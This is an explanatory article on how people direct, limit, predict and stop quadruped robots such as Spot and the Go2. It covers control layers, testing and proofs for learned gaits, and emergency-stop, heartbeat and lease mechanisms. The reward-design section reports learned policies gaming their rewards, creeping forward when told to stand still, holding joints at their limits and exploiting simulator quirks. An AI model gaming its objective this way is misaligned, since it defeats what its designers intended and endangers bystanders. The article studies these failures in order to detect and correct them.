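# Controllability and predictability of autonomous legged robots in public settings

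## Who decides what when a robot dog walks

A quadruped robot walks on four legs. Most current models are about the size of a dog, with three motors in each leg, and people commonly call them robot dogs. They climb stairs and step over obstacles that stop a wheeled robot, so companies use them on oil platforms, mines and building sites. They also walk on pavements and in corridors that the public uses. How well people can direct, limit and stop a robot dog, and predict its next move, depends a good deal on which part of its software makes which decision.

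Early walking machines such as the General Electric Walking Truck, a hydraulic load carrier, relied on a human operator. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (Frey, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) credits the engineer Marc Raibert's work with a large change in the field, from robots that keep their weight above their feet at every instant to robots that balance by constant correction. No operator can make those corrections by hand, so software had to make some of the decisions.

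### Machines, prices and uses

Boston Dynamics, an American company, put its quadruped Spot on general sale in 2020. The Robot Report's *Spot commercial availability a milestone for quadrupeds* gave the base price as $74,500, and it has stayed near that figure. The Chinese company Unitree went far lower. Unitree's *New Creature of Embodied AI*, the product page for the Go2, lists versions at $1,600, $2,800 and $4,500 before tax and freight. The journalist behind Understanding AI's *I spent $4,000 on a robot dog from China* bought the $2,800 version and paid $4,017 once tariffs and shipping were in. (Spot is larger and carries more, so the two are not quite rivals.)

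Spot weighs 32.5 kg and walks at up to 1.6 metres per second, a brisk human pace, for about 90 minutes on a battery, according to Boston Dynamics' *About Spot*. The Go2 weighs less than half as much and is faster, at 2.5 to 3.7 metres per second depending on the version. It runs for one to two hours, or two to four with the larger battery. Two other machines are common in industrial and security work. ANYmal, made by the Swiss firm ANYbotics, covers about 4 km in 90 to 120 minutes, according to the company's data sheet. Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 weighs 51 kg, moves at three metres per second and covers up to 10 km in three hours, as Electronic Design's *Working Dog[bot]* (2023) reported. Small machines are catching up on range; Unitree's AS2 weighs 18 kg and goes about 13 km on a charge, according to Antena 3's *Câinele robot care poate să joace tenis dar și să muncească* (2026).

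Frey and colleagues describe inspection as the main business for quadrupeds so far, at offshore gas plants, mines, nuclear sites and construction sites, but Unitree seems to have a different mix of customers. China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026), citing the company's prospectus, reports that Unitree sold 33,294 quadrupeds from 2023 to 2025. Chen's *Unitree Technology plans IPO filing in Q4* (2025) puts the share going to research, education and consumers at around 80%. ChinaTalk's *Unitree Goes Public* (2026) adds that buyers outside research and industry mostly want the robots for show, in shops, at tourist sites and on stage, while industrial buyers send them through subway tunnels and along gas pipelines.

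Security patrols are a smaller business, with more staff per robot. The American firm Asylon mounts cameras on Spot and says its robots have patrolled more than 150,000 miles, according to Equipment World's *DroneDog Security Robot Patrols Your Jobsites So You Don’t Have To*. Parcel delivery is still in trials. TechSpot's *Boston Dynamics tests Spot as a delivery assistant that carries packages* (2026) describes a video of one trial, in which Spot rode in a driver's van. Police forces also buy robot dogs. Seattle's bomb squad paid $360,000 for a Spot, according to TechSpot's *Seattle police bomb squad buys $360,000 Spot robot dog* (2026).

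A robot dog that a passer-by meets may be overseen from a control room or by one person with a phone. Its walking software is organised in much the same way in both cases.

### The layers of control

Frey and colleagues describe a stack of software modules that run at different speeds, because the jobs differ in how quickly they must react.

At the bottom sits motor control, at roughly 200 to 1000 updates per second (hertz, or Hz). Each joint has a target angle, and the controller turns the gap between target and reality into a torque. The usual rule is short enough to write down:

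$$\tau = k_p\,(q^{*}-q) - k_d\,\dot q$$

Here $q^{*}$ is the joint's target angle, $q$ is its actual angle and $\dot q$ is its speed, while $k_p$ and $k_d$ set the leg's stiffness and damping. Engineers write this layer by hand.

The locomotion controller comes next and runs at about 50 to 200 Hz. It takes in the joint angles, the tilt of the body and sometimes the shape of the ground, and outputs the target angles. It determines where each foot lands, in what order the legs move and how the robot recovers from a slip.

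The slow layer sits above both and runs below 30 Hz. It handles perception, mapping and the choice of where to go, and usually passes down only a simple command. In the control stack that *RK-MPC* (2026) describes, the command is a desired velocity and turning rate, and the lower layers work out everything about the feet from that. A person with a joystick normally gives input at the same point.

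The layers of a robot dog's control system can run at very different speeds. *LLM-guided Planar Loco-Manipulation for Quadruped Robots* (2026) describes an experiment that put a language model in charge of a Go2. The language model answered about once a second, while the planner below it ran at 10 Hz, the walking policy at 50 Hz and the joint controller at 200 Hz. The walking policy therefore acted about fifty times between answers. The $2,800 Go2 can reach 3.5 metres per second, and at that speed it would travel about 3.5 metres between answers. A human or language model at the top of the stack is too slow to influence how the robot responds to a stumble.

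Hand-written and learned software now mix in the middle layer, as they do in Boston Dynamics' Spot. For years Spot walked by model predictive control, in which the software simulates the next moments of movement, compares options and acts on the best. *Starting on the right foot with reinforcement learning*, the company's account of the change, reports that Spot evaluated dozens of candidate step plans in under a millisecond, used a scoring function to pick one, and fell only once in hundreds of hours. But adjusting the scoring to prevent one kind of fall risked causing another, so engineers gave part of the job to a locomotion policy, a neural network that improves by trial and error in simulation. The older controller still does the part it handled well. The company says that engineers could usually follow and debug the earlier system, but that nobody can read the policy as source code.

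Research robots cover the whole range from hand-written to learned control. The stack in *RK-MPC* is largely hand-written. *Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion with Compliant Feet* (2026) uses a learned policy to generate the motion, with a faster joint controller below it and separate safety modules beside it. *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (2026) may have the most interesting arrangement for anyone concerned with limits. A network sets targets 100 times a second, and conventional code carries them out 500 times a second. The targets must stay within fixed ranges, which a person can know without understanding the network. It can request a foothold shift of at most half a metre along each axis, and a change in forward or sideways speed of at most half a metre per second.

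In the top layer, mapping and route-following are still mostly conventional modules with clear boundaries, though learned vision is now widespread in them. Frey and colleagues expect these modules to merge into larger learned systems, but say that where to draw boundaries, if anywhere, is still actively debated. The outcome affects control because engineers can set limits at a boundary, such as a cap on the velocity the planner may request, and merging the modules would remove that particular place to set them.

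Software sets Spot's everyday speed limit, and the motors can drive the robot much faster. Its specification gives a maximum of 1.6 metres per second, but *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) reports a learned controller that ran it at over 5.2. Boston Dynamics licenses joint-level control in a kit for researchers, so the limit holds for ordinary customers partly because the company restricts their access to that control.

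### One corridor, three ways of working

There are broadly three ways to get a robot to go down the corridor of an apartment building and look for a person.

The first is teleoperation, in which a person steers from a distance in real time while watching the camera picture. The operator picks the direction, chooses a speed below the software's limit and lets go of the stick when a person appears. If a doormat slides under a foot, the locomotion controller places a recovery step before the operator notices. The operator also has a poorer view than someone standing there. Spot's sensors work to about four metres, and Boston Dynamics' *Spot Specifications* notes gaps near the hips where the depth cameras' views do not overlap. The operator does not have to be in the building. Unitree's new consumer model takes commands from a phone over 4G, according to Global Times' *Unitree’s first consumer-grade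 robotic dog priced at 43,900 yuan* (2026).

When a robot dog follows a recorded route, a person has done the steering in advance. Boston Dynamics' *Autonomy Technical Summary* describes how this works for Spot. Someone first drives the robot through the building, and the software stores places ("waypoints"), the connections between them ("edges"), and settings for how to move along each edge. On later trips, the robot compares its sensor readings with the recording, and the software keeps it inside a strip around each edge. The robot can step around a pram, but if the detour would take it too far from the recording, it reports that it is stuck, as Boston Dynamics' *GraphNav Service* explains. The same service has a looser command that names only the destination and lets the software choose among the recorded connections.

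This method is harder to use in corridors because bare walls give the sensors little to match, though printed markers on the wall help. A robot that loses its position does not recover it automatically, so an operator has to enter it. The method also requires an earlier visit, so it suits the building's own security contractor much better than a police team arriving for the first time.

Boston Dynamics' *A new perspective for facilities inspection* announced a security mode in which Spot, when it finds someone on patrol, pauses, switches on its lights, takes pictures, sends an alert and then continues along its path. Other rules can redirect or end a mission with no operator involved. The person who set up the mission decided when the robot should stop, perhaps weeks earlier and without knowing who would be in the corridor.

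The third way is an open instruction, such as "see whether anyone on this floor needs help". A planner, which may be a language model, turns the instruction into steps, deciding which doors to try and what counts as having looked. Boston Dynamics showed something similar in a two-minute company video in April 2026, described in International Business Times Australia's *(VIDEO) Boston Dynamics Spot Robot Masters To-Do List with Google Gemini AI*. Spot, with a Google Gemini model, read a handwritten list on a whiteboard and then tidied shoes, binned cans and checked a mousetrap. The video shows that the arrangement works, but not how often. The Gemini-based product that went live for enrolled customers the same month, mentioned in eWeek's *Google, Boston Dynamics Teach Robot Dog ‘Spot’ to See, Think, and Act* (2026), has the narrower job of interpreting inspection images.

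Software is taking on more of both ends of the task, though. FieldAI (2026) announced a partnership with Boston Dynamics to send Spot into sites that nobody has mapped. Boston Dynamics' *From AI insights to autonomous action with Spot and Orbit 5.2* advertises AI-driven workflows that deploy the robot when and where they detect a need, so a person might not even decide whether the robot enters the corridor.

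| Decision | Teleoperation | Recorded route | Open instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Operator, moment by moment | Whoever drove the recording; software handles small detours | Planner |
| Speed | Operator, below the software ceiling | Settings stored with the route | Planner or navigation software, below the ceiling |
| Footholds | Locomotion controller | Locomotion controller | Locomotion controller |
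| Moment to stop | Operator | End of route, a rule set in advance, or a robot stuck or lost; an operator may step in | Planner, when it treats the task as done; an operator may step in |

Autonomy here means the share of decisions that the robot's software makes without a person choosing at that moment. Every robot dog has some autonomy by this measure, because the software always chooses the footholds, as the table shows. A recorded route contains many human choices, but people made them before the walk, so they don't reduce the robot's autonomy during it.

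Real deployments move between the three modes, and one patrol could use two of them within a few minutes. Asylon's robots follow programmed routes while human analysts watch from a remote centre and can intervene. For ANYmal, Siemens lists emergency and protective stops, as well as an interface through which operators can start, pause, resume, stop and modify missions.

### Control and foresight

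Controllability is the degree to which authorised people can direct a robot, keep it within limits and stop it in time. People can have one of these abilities without the others. An operator may be able to keep a Spot within its recorded strip but unable, in that mode, to send it up a staircase it has never climbed. The owner of a Go2 can send it almost anywhere, but there may be nothing to prevent it from going too fast near a child. The ability to stop the robot has to work even when the other two have failed.

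The journalist with the Go2 had a similar problem on the way home from work in Washington. Within sight of the front door, the robot suddenly collapsed and rolled onto its back. The battery indicator showed 5% and the internal temperature was 84°C. The journalist was walking with the robot and had seen both readings on a phone. Nobody had ordered it to stop, and the journalist could not say afterwards whether heat or an empty battery had caused the collapse.

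Predictability is how well a given person can foresee what the robot will do next, so any discussion of it should specify the person. A designer knows statistics such as the hours between falls, but may be unable to explain why the policy put a foot where it did. An operator knows the robot's errand and can see the battery level, though this may warn that the battery is low without showing how much time is left, as in Washington. A bystander, someone near the robot who neither operates it nor chose to meet it, can judge only from its shape and movement. On the same commute, strangers asked whether the robot was doing surveillance. It was not, but they could not have known that from its walk. They also could not have known that its owner could make it do a handstand or leap into the air.

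A robot under firm control may still be unpredictable, as the example of two imaginary robots in the apartment corridor illustrates.

Suppose a robot dog patrols a fixed route every night at ten, and the residents know exactly where it turns. One evening its network link fails, and no stop button is within anyone's reach. The residents can still predict its route, but they cannot stop it if a man has fallen across its path. It may steer round him if its sensors detect him, but its software determines whether it does.

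An officer in a van outside controls the other robot, with a clear video feed and a working stop button, and can direct, limit or halt it at will. A woman who opens her door and finds it standing there cannot guess whether it will walk on, turn towards her or wait, because that depends on what the officer intends.

A better stop button would make the patrol robot easier to control, but it wouldn't help the woman at her door predict what the second robot will do. A sign on that robot showing its next move would help her, though the officer would have no more control than before. Sometimes improving either control or predictability makes the other worse. Rules that let a patrol robot pause or change course according to what it detects give its operators finer control, but residents can no longer rely on the habits they had learned.

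## What testing and proof can promise about a learned gait

Engineers cannot read a learned locomotion policy as source code, but they can test it in simulation or on real ground and count the failures. They can also wrap it in a simpler program and prove properties of that program. Both methods help, but neither can guarantee that a particular robot will stay upright on a particular street.

### Training a gait

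Current practice owes a lot to work on the robot ANYmal at ETH Zurich. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained walking policies entirely in simulation and then ran them on the real robot. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out movements and gradually shifts towards those that earn a high numerical score, called a reward. Training on a physical robot would take weeks or months and involve some chaotic movements. Their simulator ran about a thousand times faster than real time, and no training session took more than eleven hours on one personal computer.

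The first step is to build the simulator. Standard mechanics describes the robot's rigid parts well, but ANYmal's motors are harder to model because they contain springs and every layer of software adds a delay. The team therefore recorded less than four minutes of real leg movement, which gave over a million samples, and trained a small network to predict each motor's torque. They also trained policies with an idealised motor model and with a hand-built one that they had tuned for more than a week. With either of those, the real robot could not take a single step without falling.

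That failure is an example of the sim-to-real gap, the difference between the simulator in which a policy trained and the world where it has to walk. A good motor model narrows the gap. So does domain randomisation, in which engineers vary the simulated robot and its surroundings so that the policy cannot depend on any one version of them. Hwangbo and colleagues trained on 30 versions of ANYmal, with the masses of its parts varying by up to 15% and its joint positions by up to 2 cm. Boston Dynamics also varies stairs, ground roughness and friction. Frey and colleagues point out that a policy that works for every version is a kind of average, and does not fit the actual robot as well as it could. Some newer policies estimate the robot's properties while it walks and adjust to them.

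The policy is small. The 2019 network had two hidden layers, took in the body's state and the recent history of the joints, and produced twelve target angles in 25 microseconds. According to Frey and colleagues, locomotion policies still generally have fewer than ten million parameters, while language models have billions.

The last step is to transfer the policy to hardware, usually with no further training. In 2019, a policy for fast running did almost as well on the robot as in simulation, reaching 1.5 metres per second compared with 1.58. But Popular Science's *Watch Spot the robot dog nail a triple backflip* quotes Kumar, a Boston Dynamics engineer, as saying that when they move a trick from simulation to the robot, "it never works the first time". The engineers look through the robot's data for the cause, fix it and try again. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* measured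 the statistical difference between data from the real Spot and data from the simulator, then searched for the simulator settings that minimised it.

A simulator's accuracy seems to be a poor guide to whether the policy it produces will walk. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, tested this with a neural network that replaces ANYmal's physics simulator. Singh made 18 copies of the network and trained each a little further on data from a separate physics model. All 18 then predicted the robot's motion better than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead. But 13 of them produced policies that failed when Singh tried them out, while the less accurate original produced policies that walked. The audit took place entirely in simulation, with one gait on flat ground, so the proportions may not carry over to other robots.

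### What the reward leaves out

Designers express what they want mainly through the reward. *Bridge the Gap* (2025) gives a full table of terms for a quadruped, and three of them are enough for a simple version:

$$r = 2\,e^{-|v-v^{*}|^{2}/0.25} \;-\; 0.0002\sum_j \tau_j^{2} \;-\; n$$

Here $v$ is the robot's horizontal velocity, $v^{*}$ is the commanded velocity, $\tau_j$ is the torque at joint $j$, and $n$ is the number of times the robot collides with itself. At each step the robot receives up to 2 points for matching the commanded velocity and loses points for torque and self-collisions.

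When the command is to stand still, a robot that does so scores 2.00 on the first term, and one that drifts forward at 0.05 metres per second, or three metres a minute, scores 1.98. If drifting also reduces one motor's torque from 20 newton metres to 17, the penalty from the second term shrinks by about 0.022. That is slightly more than the 0.02 lost on the first term, so the drifting robot gets the higher total score.

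Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, found this behaviour in a simulated humanoid. It arises because the first term is flat near its peak, so a small error barely reduces the reward, while the benefit of shuffling forward grows in proportion to speed. At 0.2 metres per second the term was still at 85% of its maximum, and the robot crept forward on every command to stand. At that speed, a robot in a lift could move a metre closer to another passenger in five seconds. Bora added a penalty proportional to speed, active only when the command was zero, and the drift fell to between 0.01 and 0.04 metres per second.

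Creeping can at least be detected by measuring speed. In another of Bora's runs, the reward had no term for waist twist, and the policy held the waist at its 45-degree limit on every step. This policy looked better in the training statistics than Bora's corrected policy, with a higher average reward and fewer falls.

Quadrupeds have also learned odd behaviours. In *LoComposition* (2026), a policy that had to save energy but could not see the terrain kept a front leg stretched out to feel its way. Another policy, trained without limits on how hard it could drive the hardware, exploited quirks of the simulator. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) added penalties after earlier attempts had run joints up against their limits and, when the robot walked backwards, scraped its calves along the ground. The usual fix is to add a reward term and train again, which only works for behaviour that somebody has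 noticed.

Designers often don't specify the gait a robot learns. In 2019 the four-legged robot ANYmal learned to trot, although its reward had no term for trotting. *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the same reward made four-legged robots trot and a six-legged one pronk, lifting all its feet off the ground together.

Adding a penalty can also move a problem elsewhere. Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion*, gave ANYmal extra practice in situations that a second network rated as risky. The rating counted blows to the shank, the lower part of the leg, but not scuffs to the foot. Compared with a rival training schedule, shank strikes on a 25 cm step fell from 29.0 to 10.7 per 100 crossings, but foot scuffs doubled from 14.3 to 29.0. Standard training produced about 31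 scuffs, with wide variation, so foot scuffs may be no more common with the new method than with standard training.

### Searching for the fall

Learned gaits have a good record on rough ground. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020) reports that the earlier controller failed catastrophically in thick vegetation, while the learned one did not. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022), Miki, Lee and colleagues added terrain perception. Their ANYmal robot walked a 2.2 km Alpine trail in 78 minutes without falling, pausing for a loose shoe and a battery change. It reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 cm, while the 2020 controller began to fail at 20 cm. Boston Dynamics reports that Spot falls less often with its learned policy, but gives no rate.

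The robots have also become faster. The robot in *High-speed control and navigation for quadrupedal robots on complex and discrete terrain* (2025) needed a ready-made map and motion-capture cameras, because drift in its own position estimate made control nearly impossible. *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) describes a robot that crossed stairs, gaps and fallen branches using only onboard sensors, with momentary peaks of 6 metres per second.

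Field trials have also produced plenty of failures. In a Colorado trial, a Unitree Go1 slipped on flat ground and caught its legs in shrub stems, and people often had to untangle and reboot it, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Testing the Field Capabilities of the Unitree Go-1*. The Go1's gait may not have been a learned one. *ForEnt* (2026) collects cases of quadrupeds getting stuck over 1.7 km of forest, a shorter distance than the Alpine hike. Robots tripped on logs, sank into soft soil and came to rest with their bellies on a branch. The researchers wanted to study such cases, so the two distances are not a fair comparison of controllers, but they do show how much depends on the route.

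Engineers can test a learned gait by searching for ways to make the robot fall. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained an adversary, a second network rewarded for making the robot fall. They first tested a simple walking policy in simulation, with pushes of up to 100 newtons along each axis. Four standard tests with random or fixed pushes produced no falls in 1,000 trials, but the adversary, under the same force limit, made the robot fall every time.

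They then tested the policy that Miki and colleagues had developed. This time the adversary could send misleading speed commands of up to half a metre per second and add errors of up to 3 degrees to the robot's estimate of its orientation. This made the robot lose its balance on a flat floor, both in simulation and in reality. The attack failed when the errors were limited to 2 degrees. Errors of almost 3 degrees are realistic, since ordinary estimation errors on a flat indoor floor reached that size, but they would not normally be timed to do the most harm, as the adversary's were. The experiment therefore proves that a dangerous sequence exists, but not how often one would arise by chance.

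Within those limits, false commands and orientation errors caused falls only in combination. *SafeFall* (2025) similarly observes that real humanoid falls usually involve several faults at once, such as sensor drift and a push. People are not good at finding these combinations. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a robotics background five minutes each to topple the simple policy in simulation, and three succeeded.

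Retraining fixes weaknesses that the search found, but it can leave others. After the team added the adversary to 5% of the simulated runs, a new adversary could not topple the improved policy even with errors of 5 degrees. But in an earlier trial, the team had trained the simple policy against pushes from one side only, and a new adversary toppled it by pushing from the other.

A test can also mislead if every push comes at the same point in the robot's stride. Bora pushed a batch of simulated humanoids and found that a gentle push of 0.5 metres per second knocked over 88% of them, while a push of 2.0 from the same side knocked over 50%. All the robots had started together, so they were all at the same point in their stride when pushed, and testing more of them would not have corrected the result. With random timing, the harder push knocked over more robots: 47% of those walking fell, compared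 with 3% at the gentle push.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a robot walks for 1,000 hours without a fall. If falls happen independently at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of a clean record over $T$ hours is

$$P(\text{no falls}) = e^{-\lambda T}$$

Setting the probability of no falls in $T$ hours to 5% gives $\lambda = \ln 20 / T$, or about $3/T$. After 1,000 hours without a fall, the 95% upper bound on the fall rate is therefore about 3 per 1,000 hours. For a fleet that works 4,000 hours a day, such as a thousand robots working four hours each, the test cannot rule out 12 falls a day, though the true figure may be much lower.

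By the same calculation, a 78-minute hike without a fall only excludes rates above roughly 2.3 falls an hour. Ovinnikov and colleagues sent ANYmal up and down a staircase 50 times with their new policy and saw no shank strikes, compared with strikes in 33 of 50 trials with the old one. That is a large improvement, but the new policy could still have a true strike rate of nearly 6%.

Longer tests lower the bound, up to a point. Boston Dynamics runs a test fleet of Spots for over 2,000 hours a week. At that rate, lowering the bound for the 4,000-hour fleet to one fall a day would take 12,000 hours without a fall, or six weeks, and lowering it to one fall a year would take about 42 years.

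All of this assumes that conditions stay the same. New software, worn feet or wet pavement can change the rate, and strictly speaking the count then starts again. In Ovinnikov and colleagues' simulated stair tests, policies with standard training succeeded in 99.99% of runs at the easiest setting and 57.75% at the hardest, which had more difficult stairs and a higher commanded speed. Results from standard performance tests such as ISO 18646-5 are also limited to the conditions tested.

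Companies can also learn from the falls they do see. When Boston Dynamics can reproduce a fall in simulation, it adds the case to its training or test scenarios. But Frey and colleagues note that simulators still cannot properly represent feet tangling in vegetation or ground giving way underfoot. Such failures occurred in Colorado and in the *ForEnt* forests, and they are the hardest to feed back into training.

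### A barrier around the gait

Another approach leaves the gait alone and restricts the commands it receives. A control barrier function is a quantity $h(x)$, calculated from the state $x$ of the robot and its surroundings, that is zero or more whenever the situation is safe. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) defines safety as never leaving that set of states. A simple rule achieves this:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

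The closer $h$ gets to zero, the more slowly it is allowed to fall. Therefore $h(t) \ge h(0)\,e^{-\alpha t}$, so if $h$ starts above zero, it never drops below zero.

Let $h$ be the distance to a person minus 1 metre, and let $\alpha$ be 1 per second. At a distance of 1.5 metres, $h$ is 0.5 metres, so the gap may close at no more than $\alpha h$, or 0.5 metres per second. The robot may approach a standing person at up to that speed, but if the person is walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second, it has to back away at 0.9 metres per second or faster.

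| Distance | Fastest the gap may close | Person standing | Person approaching at 1.4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 2.0 m/s | Robot may approach at 2.0 m/s | Robot may approach at 0.6 m/s |
| 2 m | 1.0 m/s | Robot may approach at 1.0 m/s | Robot must retreat at 0.4 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 0.5 m/s | Robot may approach at 0.5 m/s | Robot must retreat at 0.9 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 | Robot may not approach | Robot must retreat at 1.4 m/s |

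In practice the rule works as a filter between the planner and the gait. *VertexCBF* (Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig, 2026) describes the usual form, in which the filter replaces the planner's command with the nearest one that satisfies the rule. A command that already satisfies the rule passes through unchanged.

The mathematical guarantee depends on assumptions about the world, including that the robot knows its distance to a person. If it measures 1.5 metres when the actual distance is 1.3 metres, it may approach at 0.5 metres per second when the rule would allow only 0.3. The calculation also leaves out people the robot cannot detect, such as someone behind a closed door.

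The filter also needs the person's speed, or a safe limit on it, and people change speed abruptly. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes trials in which a robot tracked pedestrians, calculated a barrier value for each and combined the values into one constraint. These values also relied on assumptions about how the pedestrians would move.

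Finally, the robot must be able to carry out the command. If someone runs at it at 3 metres per second from 1.5 metres away, it has to retreat at 2.5 metres per second, and Spot's ordinary limit is 1.6. With a wall behind it, it cannot retreat at all. Even when a command is feasible, the gait follows it imperfectly. In one 2019 test, ANYmal's speed was off by 0.14 metres per second on average, so an order to retreat at 0.9 might produce 0.76. In ten trials with pedestrians and a wheeled robot, Derajić and colleagues recorded no collisions, but the barrier value dipped slightly below zero, as can happen with wheel slip, delays and sensor noise.

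Reachability analysis deals with the problem of compliance in advance. It looks for every state from which the robot can stay safe, given the limits of its motors. If $c(x)$ is the safety margin in state $x$, the method calculates

$$V(x) = \sup_{u}\,\inf_{t \ge 0}\, c(x(t))$$

$V$ is the smallest margin the robot will ever have from a given state if it chooses its controls $u$ as well as possible, so states with $V$ at or above zero are safe. In the runner example, the gap closes at 1.4 metres per second even while Spot retreats at full speed. If we assume that nobody sprints at the robot for more than four seconds, Spot would have to start retreating when the runner was 6.6 metres away, but its depth cameras only work to about four metres.

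Calculating $V$ exactly becomes impractical as the number of variables grows, and the ANYmal model that Singh audited has 45. Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate $V$. Derajić and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not formally bound the approximation error. They recommend checking each trained barrier by running it from many sampled states, so the proof also depends on testing.

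### Whether anyone can certify a gait

Frey and colleagues conclude in their 2026 review that verifying and certifying the safety of controllers for legged robots "remains an open problem". Researchers have applied barrier functions to two-legged robot navigation and used reachability analysis to reduce safety violations in quadruped navigation. But robots can still do much more than anyone can formally guarantee. Defining a safe state is particularly hard when the robot sees only part of its surroundings and the ground behaves in complicated ways.

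Field evidence favors learned gaits over older, hand-written ones for robots in public places, even though engineers can at least inspect a hand-written gait. The 2020 ANYmal policy kept walking in vegetation where its predecessor failed, and Spot has fallen less since Boston Dynamics replaced part of its hand-written controller. Engineers who can read a controller still may not be able to prove that the robot won't fall, because a proof needs an accurate model of the ground, and such models are least accurate for mud and undergrowth. A rule that allowed only provable gaits could well lead to the use of robots that fall more often.

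For now, it is probably more practical to put a barrier on the velocity command and use a heavily tested gait beneath it. Engineers can then state the distance the robot should keep and the assumptions behind it. They still have to test whether the robot can step backwards on wet leaves when the barrier requires it.

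## What happens when a walking robot is told to stop

A quadruped robot needs its motors just to stand, because it balances by making constant corrections. Engineers call this actively controlled stability. A delivery cart stays where it is if its motor fails, but a walking robot that loses power falls down. This complicates the emergency stop, a function that halts the robot at once whatever its other software is doing.

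Boston Dynamics' *Spot Instructions for Use* (2023) describes several ways Spot can stop. The operator can send a stop command from the tablet. When the battery runs critically low, Spot sits, then switches off its motors. If Spot detects that it is falling, it cuts the motors immediately so that the legs don't flail.

Customers can also wire a stop device into one of the robot's payload ports. When someone triggers it, the stop takes effect within 200 milliseconds, and on flat ground the robot travels at most one more metre. The company puts the rate of dangerous failures in this circuit at 1.1 per million hours. For a fleet that works 4,000 hours a day, that is about one failure every 227 days, and a failure would matter only if somebody needed the stop before anyone noticed the fault. If the customer leaves an ordinary cap on the port instead of installing the device, Spot walks normally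 but this stop is disabled.

### Permission to keep moving

Spot also has a software stop, which Boston Dynamics' *E-Stop Service* explains. It uses a heartbeat, a steady supply of messages that permit the robot to run its motors, and the robot stops when they cease. Spot therefore stops if the radio link breaks, whereas a system that waited for a stop message would fail to stop because the message would never arrive.

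To set up the heartbeat, a program first sends the robot a configuration that lists the endpoints (the devices or programs with some control over the motors) and how long each may go without checking in. Each endpoint then registers and must keep checking in. The robot answers every check-in with a number, and the next check-in must return that number with all its binary digits flipped, so 1011 becomes 0100. A wrong answer does not reset the timer, so a program that has frozen and keeps repeating an old message will run out of time. The exchange would not stop an attacker, since anyone can flip digits. Spot relies on user accounts to keep attackers out.

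The motors can run only while every endpoint has checked in on time and none has sent a stop signal. Any one endpoint can therefore stop the robot. Adding a second supervisor lets another person stop it, but also adds a connection that can fail and stop the robot unnecessarily.

An endpoint can request either of two stop levels. CUT removes motor power at once, and the robot drops. With SETTLE_THEN_CUT, the robot tries to halt, then sits down before losing power. Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* encourages programmers to use the gentler level where possible. After a missed check-in, the robot turns off its motor power according to *Robot Services*, but sits down first according to Boston Dynamics' *AutoReturn Service*. A programmer can also drop the robot by accident, because changing the configuration while it is walking clears its endpoints and cuts the power.

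A separate mechanism, the lease, determines which program may move the robot. According to Boston Dynamics' *Lease Service*, only one program can hold the lease at a time. The holder must keep sending signals to retain it, and if the signals stop for too long, another program may claim it. A program can also take the lease by force, though the company reserves this for a person who knows what they are taking control from. The robot rejects movement commands from anything that doesn't hold the lease, including a tablet that held it a minute earlier.

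Telling Spot to halt and remain standing is an ordinary command, so it requires the lease. The lease is not among the stated conditions for motor power, so a supervisor without it should still be able to shut the robot down through a registered endpoint.

Up to software version 3.2, Spot would not power its motors until someone had set up the stop service. Since version 3.3, customers can operate the robot without it. Other automatic stops remain. According to the 2023 instructions, which cover version 3.3 and later, Spot still sits down if it loses contact with its controller. But the customer now decides whether to use the stop service's heartbeat signal, and someone who meets the robot in a corridor cannot tell whether it is in use.

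### How far it walks after the link fails

Spot sits after three seconds without contact with its controller and turns off its motors after eight. The distance it covers before it reacts is at most its speed multiplied by the waiting time:

$$d \le v\,T$$

In three seconds, Spot can travel 4.8 metres at its top speed of 1.6 metres per second, or 2.7 metres at its default setting of 0.9 metres per second.

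The robot may well stop sooner. Boston Dynamics advises Spot programmers to send short-lived movement commands and keep resending them, so that the last command expires if the program or the link fails. If the programmer set each command to last half a second, Spot would travel at most 0.8 metres at top speed before starting to stop.

This does not help on a recorded route, where navigation software on the robot can keep issuing commands after the link is lost. In that case, the stop service's timeout, which the customer sets, limits how long the robot can continue.

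| Speed setting | Command expires after 0.5 s | Robot sits after 3 s | Stop timeout of 30 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, 0.5 m/s | 0.25 m | 1.5 m | 15 m |
| Default, 0.9 m/s | 0.45 m | 2.7 m | 27 m |
| Fast, 1.6 m/s | 0.8 m | 4.8 m | 48 m |

These distances exclude the stop itself, and the 30-second timeout is only an example. Boston Dynamics allows a timeout of up to 65,530 seconds (more than 18 hours) for the endpoint that the robot's firmware checks. A battery lasts about 90 minutes, enough for 8.6 km at full speed, so a robot with that setting would run out of charge long before the missing heartbeat triggered a stop.

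Customers have reasons to choose a long timeout. In a building with thick walls, the signal comes and goes, and a robot with a short timeout would keep sitting down in the corridor. If it sat down somewhere people cannot go, the owner might not get it back. Boston Dynamics offers an option for this situation called AutoReturn, which walks Spot back along its recent path when it loses contact with its user.

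Boston Dynamics warns that AutoReturn is most likely to start when communication is poor, so the robot will probably be walking unsupervised, and that a trapped robot may keep trying to return until its battery runs low. The customer can limit how far the robot may go, but the limit is measured in a straight line, so on a winding path the robot can walk several metres further than the set distance. The stop service's timeout still applies, and a strict one may make the robot sit down partway back. The company recommends keeping both settings as low as possible. A bystander cannot easily predict whether a Spot that loses its link will sit down or turn round and walk back the way it came.

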